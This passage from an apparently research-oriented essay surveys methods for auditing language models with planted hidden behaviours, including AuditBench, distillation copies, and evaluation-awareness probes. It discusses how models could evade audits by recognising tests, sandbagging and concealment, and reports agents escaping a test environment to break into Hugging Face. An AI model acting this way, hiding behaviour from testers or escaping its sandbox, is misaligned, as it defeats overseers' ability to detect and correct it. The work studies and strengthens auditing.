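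Access to the training data helped much more. A language model that rated training conversations for concerning signs could pick out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. At that share, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 96% chance of containing at least one planted example. Planted examples could make up a far smaller share of a leading commercial model's training data, and a behaviour that nobody planted may have no obvious examples.

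### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench lets researchers compare auditing tools on many models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens per run and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the agent made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

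| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
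| Chat, and a tool that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the weights. Without the helper model, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the agent rarely used them or used them badly. The honesty tool hurt the agent's performance because it made models report faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

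Access to the weights may still be useful even if one tool gives poor results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a better version of the honesty tool on the document-trained models. An agent with the tool found 83% to 91% of the behaviours, compared with 42% to 44% without it.

The way a behaviour was trained into a model affected agents' success as much as their tools did. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, and on these models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

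Success also varied widely between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. In many extra runs, the agent would therefore only find the easy behaviours again.

Changing the method helped more with the hard models. On one that was sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat succeeded in one run out of 16, while an agent with the text-continuation tool and its helper succeeded in 15. At one success in 16, it would take about 43 runs of ordinary chat to have the same chance of at least one success as a single run with that tool.

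### Success as the search grows

The auditing games and AuditBench report success at fixed budgets, so they don't show how success grows with budget, as the jailbreak curves do. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) measured such a curve in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* for 14 of the document-trained AuditBench models. They asked each model questions such as what makes it different from other assistants, with instructions that pressed it to name a goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the auditor, then read some of the answers and described the hidden behaviour. It got at least the topic right 38% of the time after three answers and 80% after 20.

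If every answer had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached about 96% after 20 answers, so some behaviours were probably harder to spot than others. The fall in the share of failures between those two points matches a power law with an exponent of about 0.6, but two points can't show that the curve has that form.

The curve shows how quickly the auditor names a hidden behaviour when a model has one, but it is little help in determining whether a model has one. When the auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model under the same instructions, it correctly concluded that nothing was hidden only 8% of the time. It usually described a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which the model had made up under pressure.

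The researchers' main proposal is to question a copy of the suspect model instead of the suspect model itself. They made each copy by training an ordinary Llama model on a suspect model's answers to everyday requests. The copies disclosed the hidden behaviour in 65% of answers, compared with 22% for the suspect models, and the auditor could name the topic from three answers 78% of the time. For some behaviours, the rate of disclosure rose and then fell as training continued. Prasanna and colleagues think the copies learned the behaviour before they learned to hide it.

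The 65% figure uses the training stage at which each copy confessed most often, and a developer would have to check every stage to find it. The method's success also depended heavily on the models involved. Copies based on a much smaller Llama model confessed in only 18% of answers. When the suspect models had the stronger training against confession, copying raised the confession rate only from 0.3% to 7%.

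*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) measured a search for behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their intended environment during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The paper divided the incident into four kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers gave an auditing agent a general description of each kind and had the agent invent situations that might elicit it in another model, GLM 5.2.

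The agent eventually succeeded with all four behaviours, but the number of trials varied greatly. Requests for help from other agents were the rarest and took most of the computing power. Slocum and colleagues then ran the trials in waves, and a reviewer read each wave and suggested ideas for the next. This cut the compute needed for an 80% chance of seeing such a request by a factor of 2.2. The researchers had a large advantage over anyone searching for an imitator's secret, because they already knew from the incident what to look for.

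### Telling tests from real use

By the earlier estimate, an imitator that shows its hidden behaviour only outside tests must mistake a test for real use less than once in about 60 million tests to be fairly sure of passing three million. Published measurements don't come close to testing for such accuracy, and they conflict on whether larger models are better at recognising tests.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to measure how well the internal activity of 15 open models separated test prompts from deployment prompts. The separation rose with model size, roughly as a power law, across models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, because of concerns that they had seen test material in training.

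*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and tested more sizes within that family. The table shows some of the results. The last column shows how accurately the models answered when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.71 | 56% |
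| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 51% |

Recognition rose and fell with size among the Qwen models and declined with size among the Gemma models. This is good evidence against a single law for all families, but it doesn't show what happens in much larger models. The clues that models rely on may also change with size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studied models with fewer than 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones relied less on a prompt's format and more on its context. A developer can fix a telltale format fairly easily, but making the whole situation realistic takes much more work.

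These scores are a poor guide to an imitator's chance of being caught, because they average over easy and hard cases. A model with a mediocre average could still be nearly certain in a few cases, and an imitator could act only in those. Manek's test set had 200 test prompts and 200 deployment prompts. A model that mistook none of the test prompts for real use could still have a true error rate as high as 1.5%. Measuring an error rate near one in 60 million would take hundreds of millions of tests.

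*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it might be in a test. Models that suspect a test do not always behave better. In one run by Slocum and colleagues, GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test of its abilities, and this encouraged it to try hacks outside the task. During the real incident, OpenAI's agents also recognised a well-known public test and broke into Hugging Face anyway.

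### Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a natural behaviour might be spread more widely. The trigger scanner's success also depended on the model having memorised examples of the planted behaviour, and there might be no such examples for a natural one.

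Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models had learned directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could have read their plans. A model that arrived at sandbagging through its own reasoning might reveal its plans this way, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and become harder to detect.

Some models may be hard to audit because their planted behaviour is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3 14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. The main AuditBench results come from Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama. But Prasanna and colleagues found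 that some of those with the stronger training against confession behaved incoherently and seemed to have lost much of their knowledge of their own behaviour, so their failure to confess may be partly due to damage rather than concealment.

One reply to the objection is to plant behaviours in many ways, as AuditBench does. This guards against a tool that works on only one kind of model, but the fall from 51.3% to 22.2% between training methods also means that no single figure can predict success on natural behaviours. Another reply is to search ordinary models. Anthropic's agents found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, including a tendency for conversations to drift into what the company calls spiritual bliss. Such searches show that the tools can find behaviours nobody planted, but nobody knows how many they missed, so the searches can't give a success rate.

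A more serious gap, which Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge, is that no planted model yet reliably evades audits by recognising them. This is probably an imitator's best protection, and the experiments leave it out, so the auditors' failures deserve more weight than their successes. If auditors can miss a loyalty that appears in 70% of the relevant conversations, the same methods are unlikely to do better against a model that also acts on that loyalty only when nobody is testing it, unless the model leaves evidence elsewhere, such as in its written reasoning.
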